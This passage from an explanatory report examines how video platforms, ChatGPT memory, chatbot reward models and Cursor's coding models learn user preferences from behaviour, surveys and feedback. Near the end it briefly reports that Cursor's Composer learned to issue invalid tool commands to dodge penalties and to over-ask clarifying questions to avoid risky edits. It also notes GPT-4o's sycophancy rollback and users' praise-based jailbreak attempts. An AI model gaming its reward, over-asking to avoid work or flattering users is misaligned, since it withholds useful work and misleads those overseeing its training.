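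Netflix had 10 billion ratings, so it was not short of them overall, which makes it the best case for the view that ratings predicted viewing poorly. But the ratings in Yellin's example may still have been accurate, because a person can sincerely think a documentary is excellent and still put on a comedy after work. Netflix had asked how much people liked a film but used the answers to predict what they would watch next. It published no figures for the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much of the silly films' lead came from members' tastes and how much from what Netflix displayed most prominently.

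### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube's first big change was from one behavioural signal to another. In March 2012 it told video makers, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, that it had been choosing recommendations by how many clicks they got and would now give more weight to how long people watched. It compared the old method to recommending television programmes by how many people had flicked past them.

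Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. One has a misleading title, so 20 people click on it but leave after a minute. The other gets 10 clicks from people who stay for five minutes. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by watch time, averaging 30 seconds per showing compared with 12 seconds for the first.

When YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system, views immediately fell by 20%, according to the company's 2021 account of its recommendations. In August 2012, YouTube wrote that total viewing time had risen straight away. If both reports describe the same change, people watched for at least 25% longer per view. YouTube also reported higher user retention in the long term, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of platforms' experience by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues.

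When it explained the change in August 2012, YouTube said it had "a lot of growing to do" because households still watched several hours of television a day. It also took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and expected more revenue for video creators. It did not mention the cost of asking viewers for their opinions. Both the old and new signals were cheap to collect, but the new one served YouTube's goals better.

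### Why the 2016 model learned from watches

By 2016 YouTube had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and ran surveys, but it trained its recommender on what users watched. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system with two stages. The first stage picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and its training treated each video a user completed as a positive example. The second stage ranked the candidates by expected watch time.

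The shift from ratings to behaviour happened mainly because there was far more behavioural data. YouTube had many more viewing records than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the difference mattered most for obscure videos. If a video has 2,000 views and three ratings, a recommender can use the views to link it to other videos that the same people watched, but it can learn almost nothing from the ratings about who would enjoy it. A recommender trained on ratings would have worked mainly for videos that were already popular.

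The engineers regarded watching as an imperfect measure of what people wanted. They wrote that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" and had to model noisy behavioural signals instead (quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016). They preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos and watch time better captured engagement, meaning how much people used the product. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were rare, and they didn't measure the viewing time that the ranking stage was supposed to predict.

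### Surveys for a few, predictions for everyone

YouTube then started asking more people what they thought of videos. Fortune (2019) quotes a spokeswoman as saying the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", partly by using surveys. Arab News reported in 2017 that YouTube had added a survey-based feature that January and was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked users whether a video from the past week was among the best they had watched, among the worst or somewhere in between. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said he had been moved by a recording of a speech and realised that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He also worried that people felt they had wasted their evenings on the site.

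In the surveys YouTube described in 2021, viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five stars. Most people never receive a survey about a given video, or ignore it, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered.

YouTube hasn't published how it combines these predictions with its other signals, but a simple method would be to multiply the expected watch time by the probability of a high rating. Suppose someone would watch a string of random clips for 20 minutes, with a 25% chance of rating them highly, or a language lesson for 10 minutes, with an 80% chance. Watch time alone would rank the clips first, but the lesson would rank first on expected valued watchtime, with 8 minutes to the clips' 5. A few people's survey answers can therefore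 change what the system recommends to someone who has never filled in a survey, although it still infers that person's rating from their behaviour.

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and checks how well the model predicts them. Such predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey models' predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak are of little use for judging whether one person will like one video, but they may still improve recommendations on average when a platform makes billions of them.

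Checking predictions against withheld answers also can't show what people who never answered would have said. *USM* (2024) describes a correction that uses a second model to estimate how likely each user is to submit a survey after seeing it. Each answer then counts in inverse proportion to that probability. Suppose a video service surveys 500 heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 40% reply, and 500 light users, of whom 40% are satisfied and 10% reply. It gets 250 answers, 72% of them positive, although only 60% of the whole group are satisfied. If each heavy user's answer counts 2.5 times and each light user's counts 10 times, the estimate becomes 60%. The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to reply.

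### Too few ratings, or poor predictors?

Recommender systems may have moved away from ratings because people gave too few of them, or because ratings predicted viewing less well than past viewing did. The television service had no ratings and YouTube's 2016 system had too few for most of its videos, which fits the first explanation. Volkovs and Yu, in *Effective Latent Models for Binary Feedback in Recommender Systems*, also cite the lower cost and greater quantity of behavioural data. The shortage has continued. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video recommender that learns from users' answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" and reports that these answers are extremely sparse.

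Ratings can also be scarce because users don't know how to give them. A survey in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that nearly half of the users surveyed didn't know about YouTube's "Not interested" button. In tests with simulated accounts, the button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. YouTube could probably collect more of this feedback by making the button easier to notice, just as Netflix collected more ratings by changing the stars to thumbs, so how much users tell a company depends partly on its design choices.

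The second explanation fits Netflix better. It also fits YouTube's decision, which Arab News reported, to put less emphasis on thumbs because people meant different things by them. To tell the two explanations apart, a company could take members who had rated many titles and compare predictions from 50 of their ratings with predictions from 50 of their viewing records. Netflix's announcement included no such test, so its claim that behaviour mattered more may reflect better information in each viewing record or just a much larger number of records.

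Neither explanation accounts for why YouTube went back to asking users. By 2017 it had viewing data from 1.5 billion users, and Arab News reported that its chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. Cunningham and colleagues offer a commercial reason for surveys. Their review came from a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items. The participants agreed that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing them chronologically. The review concludes that platforms can keep even more users by also using measures of quality and asking people what they want to see.

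The choice of signal depends heavily on what the company is trying to predict. Few signals predict what someone will watch tonight better than a record of what they watched last week, but their opinion of those videos may help the company predict whether they will still be using the service in a year. The evidence for this comes largely from people who work on these systems, and platforms have published few of the underlying experiments.

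### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Netflix has kept its thumbs ratings, and in 2022 it added a double thumbs-up for titles that people love. But its newer models learn mainly from behaviour. In March 2025, engineers wrote on the company's technology blog about a large model that learns from members' interaction histories much as a language model learns from text. They gave a full-length film more weight in training than a five-minute trailer, an approach similar to Hu and colleagues' confidence weights.

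YouTube now combines behavioural data with direct feedback such as surveys, likes and dislikes. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land that the system aims for long-term value to the user, and that no single metric is a good indicator of it. Surveys help YouTube distinguish between people who keep watching a video because they enjoy it and those who are waiting for a payoff that never comes. Beaupré also said that signals are weighted differently for different people and devices. A like or dislike may carry more information on a phone, where it is easier to give, while time spent may matter more on a television.

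Viewing time remains important to YouTube's business. On an October 2025 investor call, Google's chief business officer credited recommendations with "robust watch time growth", according to PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change*.

Meta has adopted a method like YouTube's for Facebook's short videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks randomly chosen viewers "How well does this video match your interests?" and uses the answers to improve its recommendations. Meta says that likes and watch time don't fully capture how good a match is, because that depends on a video's mood, style and sound as well as its topic. It expects better matches to bring people back to the app more often, which gives it a business reason to ask.

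In June 2026, according to PPC Land, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart. This removed one of its simplest ways of asking viewers about their preferences. The effort of asking can't easily explain the decision, because the button already existed and pressing it took a single tap.

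## How AI assistants infer preferences from conversations and use

People tell an AI assistant a great deal in words, while a video service has to rely on clicks and viewing time. Someone who wants help with a cover letter describes their career, and someone who asks for dinner ideas may mention that they don't eat meat. Developers use this information in two ways. An assistant can write notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations, a feature companies call memory. A developer can also train the model on many people's conversations, which changes its answers for everyone.

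### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT can save details about its users when they ask it to or without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it leaves an entry in the conversation log. The researchers found 2,050 such entries, from 65 of the 80 users, and traced each one to the user's message just before it.

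The researchers then searched those messages for words that signal a request, such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages contained one, so ChatGPT made 96% of the memories without a detected request. The search could miss requests phrased differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The search terms listed in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if there were three times as many requests, ChatGPT would still have made nearly nine in ten memories without one.

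Many of these memories concern what people want. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each memory with any of seven kinds of mental state, including beliefs, emotions and desires. It found at least one kind in 52% of the memories. Desires, which include preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of that group, so about 38% of all memories recorded something the user wanted. Other memories were more intimate, such as a note that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them 93% of the time on average.

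The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing data that the law specially protects, such as details about health or religion. These labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time. The 28% is also probably too low under the legal definition, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person and so usually includes a note about someone's tastes in their own account.

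About 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI says in *Your Year with ChatGPT* that it trains ChatGPT not to remember such details unless the user explicitly asks. Some of these participants may have asked. OpenAI also warns in its current guidance that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it, as Garimella notes in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*.

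Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. They describe this as 84% of the memories being directly grounded in what users had said, but the figure doesn't count grounded memories. The history included earlier memories, and common words will match by chance in any long text. The overlap with the message that triggered the memory was only 47%.

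In a second test, which gives a better idea of accuracy, GPT-4o read the history and judged how well it supported each memory. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see. One of the weakly supported memories was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. That is probably right, but the person might have been choosing a present for someone else.

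A memory can also match the user's words and still mislead, because the preference may have been temporary. If the woman going to New York asks for a quiet hotel after one bad night, ChatGPT may note that she prefers quiet hotels and apply this to a trip next year.

People could often get the same help while revealing less about themselves. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite questions without describing the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with 36 questions, the researchers judged that about nine in ten of the rewritten versions got equally useful answers.

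### From saved notes to background summaries

The study covers memories that ChatGPT saved during a conversation, as the feature did when it launched in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes that system as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. That description is hard to reconcile with the 96% figure unless a plain statement like "I'm vegetarian" also counts as a strong cue.

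In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which picks out useful details from past chats. The June 2026 version combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. The donated-data study would be harder to repeat on these memories, because a memory may not come from any single message.

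OpenAI's internal tests suggest that ChatGPT's new memory system follows users' preferences more reliably. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, ChatGPT's score on this measure rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3%. The tests check, for instance, whether someone who has said they are vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes, but not whether the system correctly infers preferences that users never stated. If an inferred preference is wrong, following it more reliably makes the answers worse.

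Inferring preferences takes computing power, which costs money. OpenAI said it could offer the new system to free users only after cutting the computing power it needed by a factor of about five. Further cuts would make inference cheaper, but answering a question would take users as long as before.

The new version also lets users read a summary of the memories ChatGPT has saved about them and mark an entry with "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI therefore guesses first and leaves users to object. Corrections substituted well for questions in tests of REVOIR, the assistant that calculates whether to ask, but users in those tests could see each mistake.

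The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI admits users can't see everything the system holds about them. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to remove it from any files or connected apps where it also appears.

### Copied answers and missing dislikes

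Conversations can also change the model itself. OpenAI may use a user's chats and saved memories to improve its models for everyone if the user has left the relevant setting on. To learn from a conversation, a developer needs to know which answers were good, but *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up.

Copying is one possible substitute for asking users whether an answer was useful. If someone copies an answer, they probably found it useful, so a developer can label the answer a success and use it to train a reward model. It is harder to know what to do with answers that nobody copied.

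Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers in prose and 1,000 in code, and users are satisfied with 60% of each. Satisfied users copy prose 10% of the time, because they can usually read it in place, and code 50% of the time, because they need to paste it somewhere. Dissatisfied users copy nothing.

| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, copied | 60 | 300 |
| Satisfied, not copied | 540 | 300 |
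| Dissatisfied, not copied | 400 | 400 |
| Copy rate | 6% | 30% |

If the developer counts every answer that users don't copy as a failure, the reward model will learn that code succeeds five times as often as prose. A chatbot trained on its scores might then answer with a script when a paragraph would be enough.

Data on which answers users copy contain no reliable negative examples, since many uncopied answers satisfied the user. Hu, Koren and Volinsky had the same problem with television programmes that viewers hadn't watched. The data also have selection bias, because satisfied users are more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others. If the copying rate were 10% for both prose and code, a reward model trained on these data would underestimate satisfaction but would still rank the two equally.

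Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction that they call ImplicitRM. It estimates two probabilities for every answer. One is the probability $s$ that the answer satisfies the user, and the other is the probability $a$ that the user would act on their satisfaction by copying it. A copy requires both, so its probability is $s \times a$. If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that they were satisfied anyway is

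$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{s(1-a)}{1-sa}$$

For prose, $s$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.1, which gives $0.54 / 0.94$, or about 57%. For code, $a$ is 0.5 and the result is 43%. The reward model treats each uncopied prose answer as 57% of a success and 43% of a failure. The 940 uncopied prose answers therefore add up to 540 successes, and the 60 copied answers bring the total to 600 out of 1,000, which is the true figure. The same calculation for code also gives 600.

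A developer doesn't know $s$ and $a$ in advance. ImplicitRM starts with rough estimates and uses them to divide the uncopied answers among three groups: satisfied users who don't tend to copy, dissatisfied users who would have copied a good answer, and dissatisfied users who wouldn't have. Copied answers go into a fourth group, of satisfied users who copy. The method then retrains both estimates on these groups and repeats.

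The researchers prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because copying reveals only the product of $s$ and $a$. A copy rate of 6% would also occur if prose satisfied 6% of users and all of them copied it. If ImplicitRM started from those estimates, the formula would not correct them. It can distinguish the two cases only through patterns in the text that affect satisfaction and copying differently. A developer could also survey some of the people who read prose answers. If 60% of them said they were satisfied, a 6% copy rate would imply that satisfied readers copy 10% of the time.

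The evidence for ImplicitRM comes from simulated behaviour. The researchers took three public collections of answers with explicit ratings and hid many of the ratings, as if only some satisfied users had acted. They tested how well reward models could recover the original ratings. In a collection about safety, a model that treated every unlabelled answer as a failure explained 55% of the variation in the ratings, the best rival correction explained 75%, and ImplicitRM explained 79%. In a collection about helpfulness, the figures were 12%, 28% and 31%. The correction helped most when few satisfied users acted.

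In these simulations, nobody copied an answer they disliked. Real users might copy a wrong answer by accident, or to make fun of it in a message to a friend. The researchers acknowledge that misclicks need further work. Several work for the social media company Xiaohongshu, and like Volkovs and Yu, they cite the lower cost of behavioural data.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Most readers who are satisfied with a prose answer neither copy nor rate it, but they still scroll and move the mouse. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether mouse and eye movements show which answer someone prefers in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They analysed data from 59 crowd workers who asked chatbots about topics they wanted to learn more about. In 695 tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side and said which was better. Meanwhile, a website recorded the position of the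 mouse about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the workers were looking.

Reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The answers came from capable models and seldom contained obvious mistakes, so little in the text distinguished them. Accuracy rose to 64% when Chang and colleagues added measurements of how the workers read, such as how far they got through each answer.

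Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, partly because people had to use the mouse to scroll through long answers. This matters commercially because any website can record mouse activity, while gaze tracking needs access to a camera. The 64% figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements from the full dataset before testing the model on parts of the same data. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, while people at home may skim.

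Like the video platforms' weak predictions of survey answers, this noisy signal can still help on average. In the researchers' training experiments with eight language models, the behavioural data nearly tripled the improvement in answer quality. But their method still began by asking workers which answer they preferred, and without those stated preferences the software could not have learned what a pause or a scroll meant.

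### Complaints in the next message

Unlike copying an answer, complaining about it gives the developer evidence that it failed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for complaints in two large collections of conversations. One came from a site where people compare chatbots, and the other, WildChat, came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. The paper counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out or corrected a mistake, or asked for something that was missing.

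For example, they interpret "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the previous answer fell short. But perhaps the user hadn't thought about labels until they saw the plot. In that case, the first answer helped them work out what they wanted, and a developer who treats it as a failure will penalise it for doing so.

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Labelling a million conversations by hand would be impractical, so they used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically. When it labelled every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

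On the site for comparing chatbots, many users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of these answers too. Training on approval can also encourage flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from 20,000 conversations in each collection, either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of new answers. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 fairly short questions, using the complaint raised the score in three of four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaint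 lowered the score in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it.

Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench's requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. If so, complaints are most useful for teaching a model to handle vague requests, where a clarifying question would also help most.

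*DRIFT* describes another way to use complaints. It draws on 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 labelled about 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. GPT-4 derived its criteria from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a small number of explicit ratings helped label a much larger set.

The developer uses each complaint to create a pair of answers. The rejected answer is the one the user complained about. To get the preferred answer, the developer gives the model in training the complaint and an instruction to do better, and the model writes a new answer. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the improved model writes new preferred answers for the next round. The developer doesn't have to pay anyone to write or choose a good answer, but nobody checks that the new answer is better.

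Wang, Li and colleagues report that the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After a correction for judges' tendency to favour long answers, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the gain may have come from length. AI judges scored both tests, and the people who had complained never saw the new answers.

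### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors can collect clearer signals than chatbots because a programmer usually either accepts a suggestion or keeps typing. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can insert by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains on the results.

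Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants it to make a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept. The company can give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

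$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The threshold works like Horvitz's threshold for opening a calendar, but the model learns it from rewards. If Cursor wanted a threshold of 50%, it could set the rewards at 0.5 and −0.5. The real rewards are more complicated and also depend on a suggestion's size. Cursor chooses these rewards, just as X chooses its ranking weights.

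Cursor trains its code-suggestion model on how users respond to suggestions, without having to ask them anything. It releases a new version, collects responses and trains on them in a cycle that takes about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), with fewer interruptions.

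Even here, someone has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for another coding assistant. The system records a rejection if the programmer makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends fifteen seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it.

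Pressing Tab also shows only what the programmer wanted at that moment, and they may delete the code a minute later. Cursor uses later signals for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor checks whether Composer's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Code that stays is better evidence of what the user wanted than code accepted at a glance, although programmers also leave code in place because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. In a trial with users, the share of edits that stayed rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

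Composer also learned to raise its reward in ways that didn't help users. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as the one for reading files. The model learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty.

Composer also learned to ask for clarification more often instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never pushed it back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

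If the economic argument is right, developers who learn from behaviour will build assistants that ask too few questions. Composer instead asked too many, because its reward did not account for the user's effort in answering them.

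## What behavioural data is worth to a company

Cursor learns from programmers who are writing code anyway. An AI developer that wants deliberate comparisons of two answers usually has to hire people to make them, and the going rate for this work gives an idea of how much money behavioural data can save. If saving money were the main motive, companies would lose interest in behavioural data once a cheaper alternative appeared, as has already happened for some purposes.

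### The price of a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one human preference label cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's price for classifying text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave a range of $0.10 to $0.70 for annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) put the cost at $1.30 to $1.55, which is the $60,000 that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers divided by the number of examples they produced. Some annotators cost much more. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a labelling company set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education, so a five-minute comparison costs between $2.33 and $7.50.

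These are the prices of asking annotators. Users tap a thumbs-up button for free, and asking them to do so harms the company only if the request annoys them. But the prices matter to a developer choosing between hiring annotators and learning from its logs.

Logged signals cost money too. The company has to store them, filter out bots and accidental clicks, and comply with privacy law. Suppose this costs $2 million a year. A service that records a billion signals a year pays 0.2 cents for each, while a start-up with the same costs and only a million signals pays $2, more than the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a human label. But if the large service needs 100 clicks to learn as much as it would from one deliberate comparison, it pays 20 cents for the same information. That is still less than a sixth of $1.30, but the saving is smaller than the price per signal suggests.

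An AI model can supply a label for less than either. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per example for conversations that one model wrote and another judged. They then spent equal budgets on human and AI-generated data and trained three small open models on each. For training a helpful chatbot, $1,000 could buy 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. The AI-labelled data did at least as well at every equal budget on this task. Human data overtook it for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. On a summarisation task, human data never caught up.

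An AI judge scored these tests too, and it might have favoured the AI-generated data. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its decisions, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

A company that wanted only the cheapest labels could therefore stop collecting behavioural data for tasks like these. But an AI judge can estimate only which of two answers people in general would prefer. It has no record that the woman going to New York stayed in the city centre on five of her last six trips. Behavioural data is valuable mainly because it concerns particular people and keeps arriving as their tastes and the available products change.

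### A by-product that improves the product

A hotel site needs to record searches and bookings to run its service. It can reuse those records to rank hotels, detect fraud, sell advertising and train models that nobody had planned when the customer booked. A survey answer is usually less reusable because somebody wrote the question for one purpose. Veldkamp and Chung's *Data and the Aggregate Economy* compares the economics of data with learning by doing, in which a business gets better at its work by doing more of it.

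This can create a loop in which more users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. But the improvement slows as data accumulate. Suppose 20% of the people who look at a hotel go on to book it. A site with records of 100 visitors can estimate that percentage to within about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 visitors the margin falls to 0.8 points, and with a million to 0.08. For this hotel, the medium-sized site has a clear advantage over the small one, but the largest gains almost nothing more. Additional users still help with obscure places, because a site with a million visitors to its popular hotels may have only a hundred to a guesthouse in Queens.

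Ratings can feed the same loop, as they did on MovieLens, but only through the users who give them.

### How one person's data makes another's cheaper

Data about one person can also reveal something about similar people. Economists call this a data externality, because the person who shares the data doesn't bear all of the consequences. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this externality lowers the price a company has to pay for consent.

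In the model's simplest example, a company wants to predict the tastes of two people. Each person's taste is a number with a variance of 1, and the two numbers have correlation $\rho$. Each person can share data equal to their taste plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The model measures what the company learns by how much the data reduce the expected squared error of its prediction. Let $v$ be the payment that would compensate someone for the company learning their taste exactly.

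If only one person shares, her data remove half of the company's uncertainty about her, so she wants $v/2$. If the other person shares too, the company already knows part of what she could reveal, and she will accept

$$\text{price} = v\,\frac{(2-\rho^2)^2}{2(4-\rho^2)}$$

Suppose the two people are the woman going to New York and her sister in Queens, and their tastes have a correlation of 0.9. Each would want $100 for complete knowledge of her tastes, but that knowledge is worth only $50 to the company. If their tastes were unrelated, the company wouldn't buy from either, because one woman's data would be worth $25 to it and she would want $50. Because their tastes are correlated, the company can profit by buying from both.

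| | One sister shares | Both share |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each sister who shares | $50.00 | $22.20 |
| Total payment | $50.00 | $44.40 |
| Value of the data to the company | $45.25 | $62.70 |
| Company's profit | −$4.75 | $18.30 |
| Sisters' combined loss of privacy | $90.50 | $125.40 |

The company pays less for both sisters' data than for one sister's alone. Once one sister has shared her data, the other has lost $40.50 worth of privacy whatever she does, and refusing would protect only another $22.20 worth. Both sisters are in this position, so both accept the company's money. After the payments, they are $81 worse off between them, while the company gains only $18.30.

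The sisters could avoid this by both refusing. If each expected the other to refuse, each would refuse any offer below $50. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when either outcome is possible, users settle on the one the company prefers. They find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices and may leave people worse off.

In Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, other people's data can also help. A company buys data from consumers and sells what it learns to a seller, who uses it to set individual prices. It also shares the information with the consumers, who may be unsure how much they would like the product. Let $G_c$ be the share of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that the consumer newly learns about, and $G_s$ the share that the seller learns about. The consumer's gain from the exchange, before any payment for the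 data, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}G_c - \tfrac{3}{8}G_s$$

If the consumer already knows exactly what she wants and the seller learns 80%, she loses 0.3 through higher or less suitable prices, while the seller gains only 0.2. If she knows nothing beforehand and both learn 80%, she gains 0.1 and the seller still gains 0.2. Recommendations based on other travellers' bookings are therefore most useful to someone who has never been to New York.

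In this model, too, the company compensates people only for what their own data add. As the number of consumers grows, each person's contribution shrinks and so does the payment. Bergemann and colleagues note that most platforms compensate people with free services instead of money. They also find that if the seller can tailor products as well as prices, the company does best by passing on information about individual tastes but not about individual willingness to pay.

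Data externalities alone don't explain why a company would infer preferences instead of asking, because a survey answer reveals as much about similar people as a click does. But answering a survey takes time as well as giving up privacy, and the externality lowers the price of the privacy without making the survey any shorter. A company can also infer the preferences of people who refuse to answer, as long as enough people like them have used the service.

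### Taking personal data out of recommendations

The most direct way to measure what personal data are worth is to stop using them, as in an experiment reported in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. On an ordinary day in summer 2019, the homepage algorithm used one group's demographic details, browsing, clicks and purchases to recommend products. For the other group, the same algorithm could use only data about products and merchants, so it mostly recommended popular products.

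Without personal data, the share of recommended products that people clicked on fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. CKGSB (2024), the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that sales through the homepage recommendations fell by 81% and the number of products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000. Those sales fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

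The 81% figure covers only what people bought through the recommendations. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also tracked what the same customers bought through search. Average sales per customer through recommendations fell from 1.363 to 0.257, a loss of 1.106, but sales through search rose by 0.584, recovering 53% of the loss. Yuan and colleagues also report that customers made 6.4% more purchases through search. If that percentage refers to spending, search sales had been about 9.1 per customer, and total sales through the two channels fell by only about 5%.

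A search query is closer to a stated preference than to a behavioural signal, because the customer types it to tell the site what they want. When Alibaba stopped inferring preferences, customers told it more about what they wanted by searching more and using longer, more specific queries in the product category that had interested them most. Yuan and colleagues suggest that platforms facing strict privacy rules could make the search bar more prominent.

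Alibaba didn't ask customers about their interests to replace the missing data, so the experiment doesn't show how well recommendations would have worked if it had. The experiment also lasted only one day, too short for customers to change their habits or for the company to redesign its homepage. Some of the demand came from the recommendations themselves. Without personal data, the homepage showed about four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture, and customers then searched for 20% more of them, even if they had shown little interest before.

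Netflix data also suggest that personalisation is valuable, though the estimated effects are smaller than Alibaba's headline figures. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million American members among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Returning to matrix factorisation, the family of methods that Hu, Koren and Volinsky used for television, would reduce engagement by 4%. That figure measures the value of better algorithms, since matrix factorisation also learns from viewing records, so the 12% is closer to the value of data about individual members.

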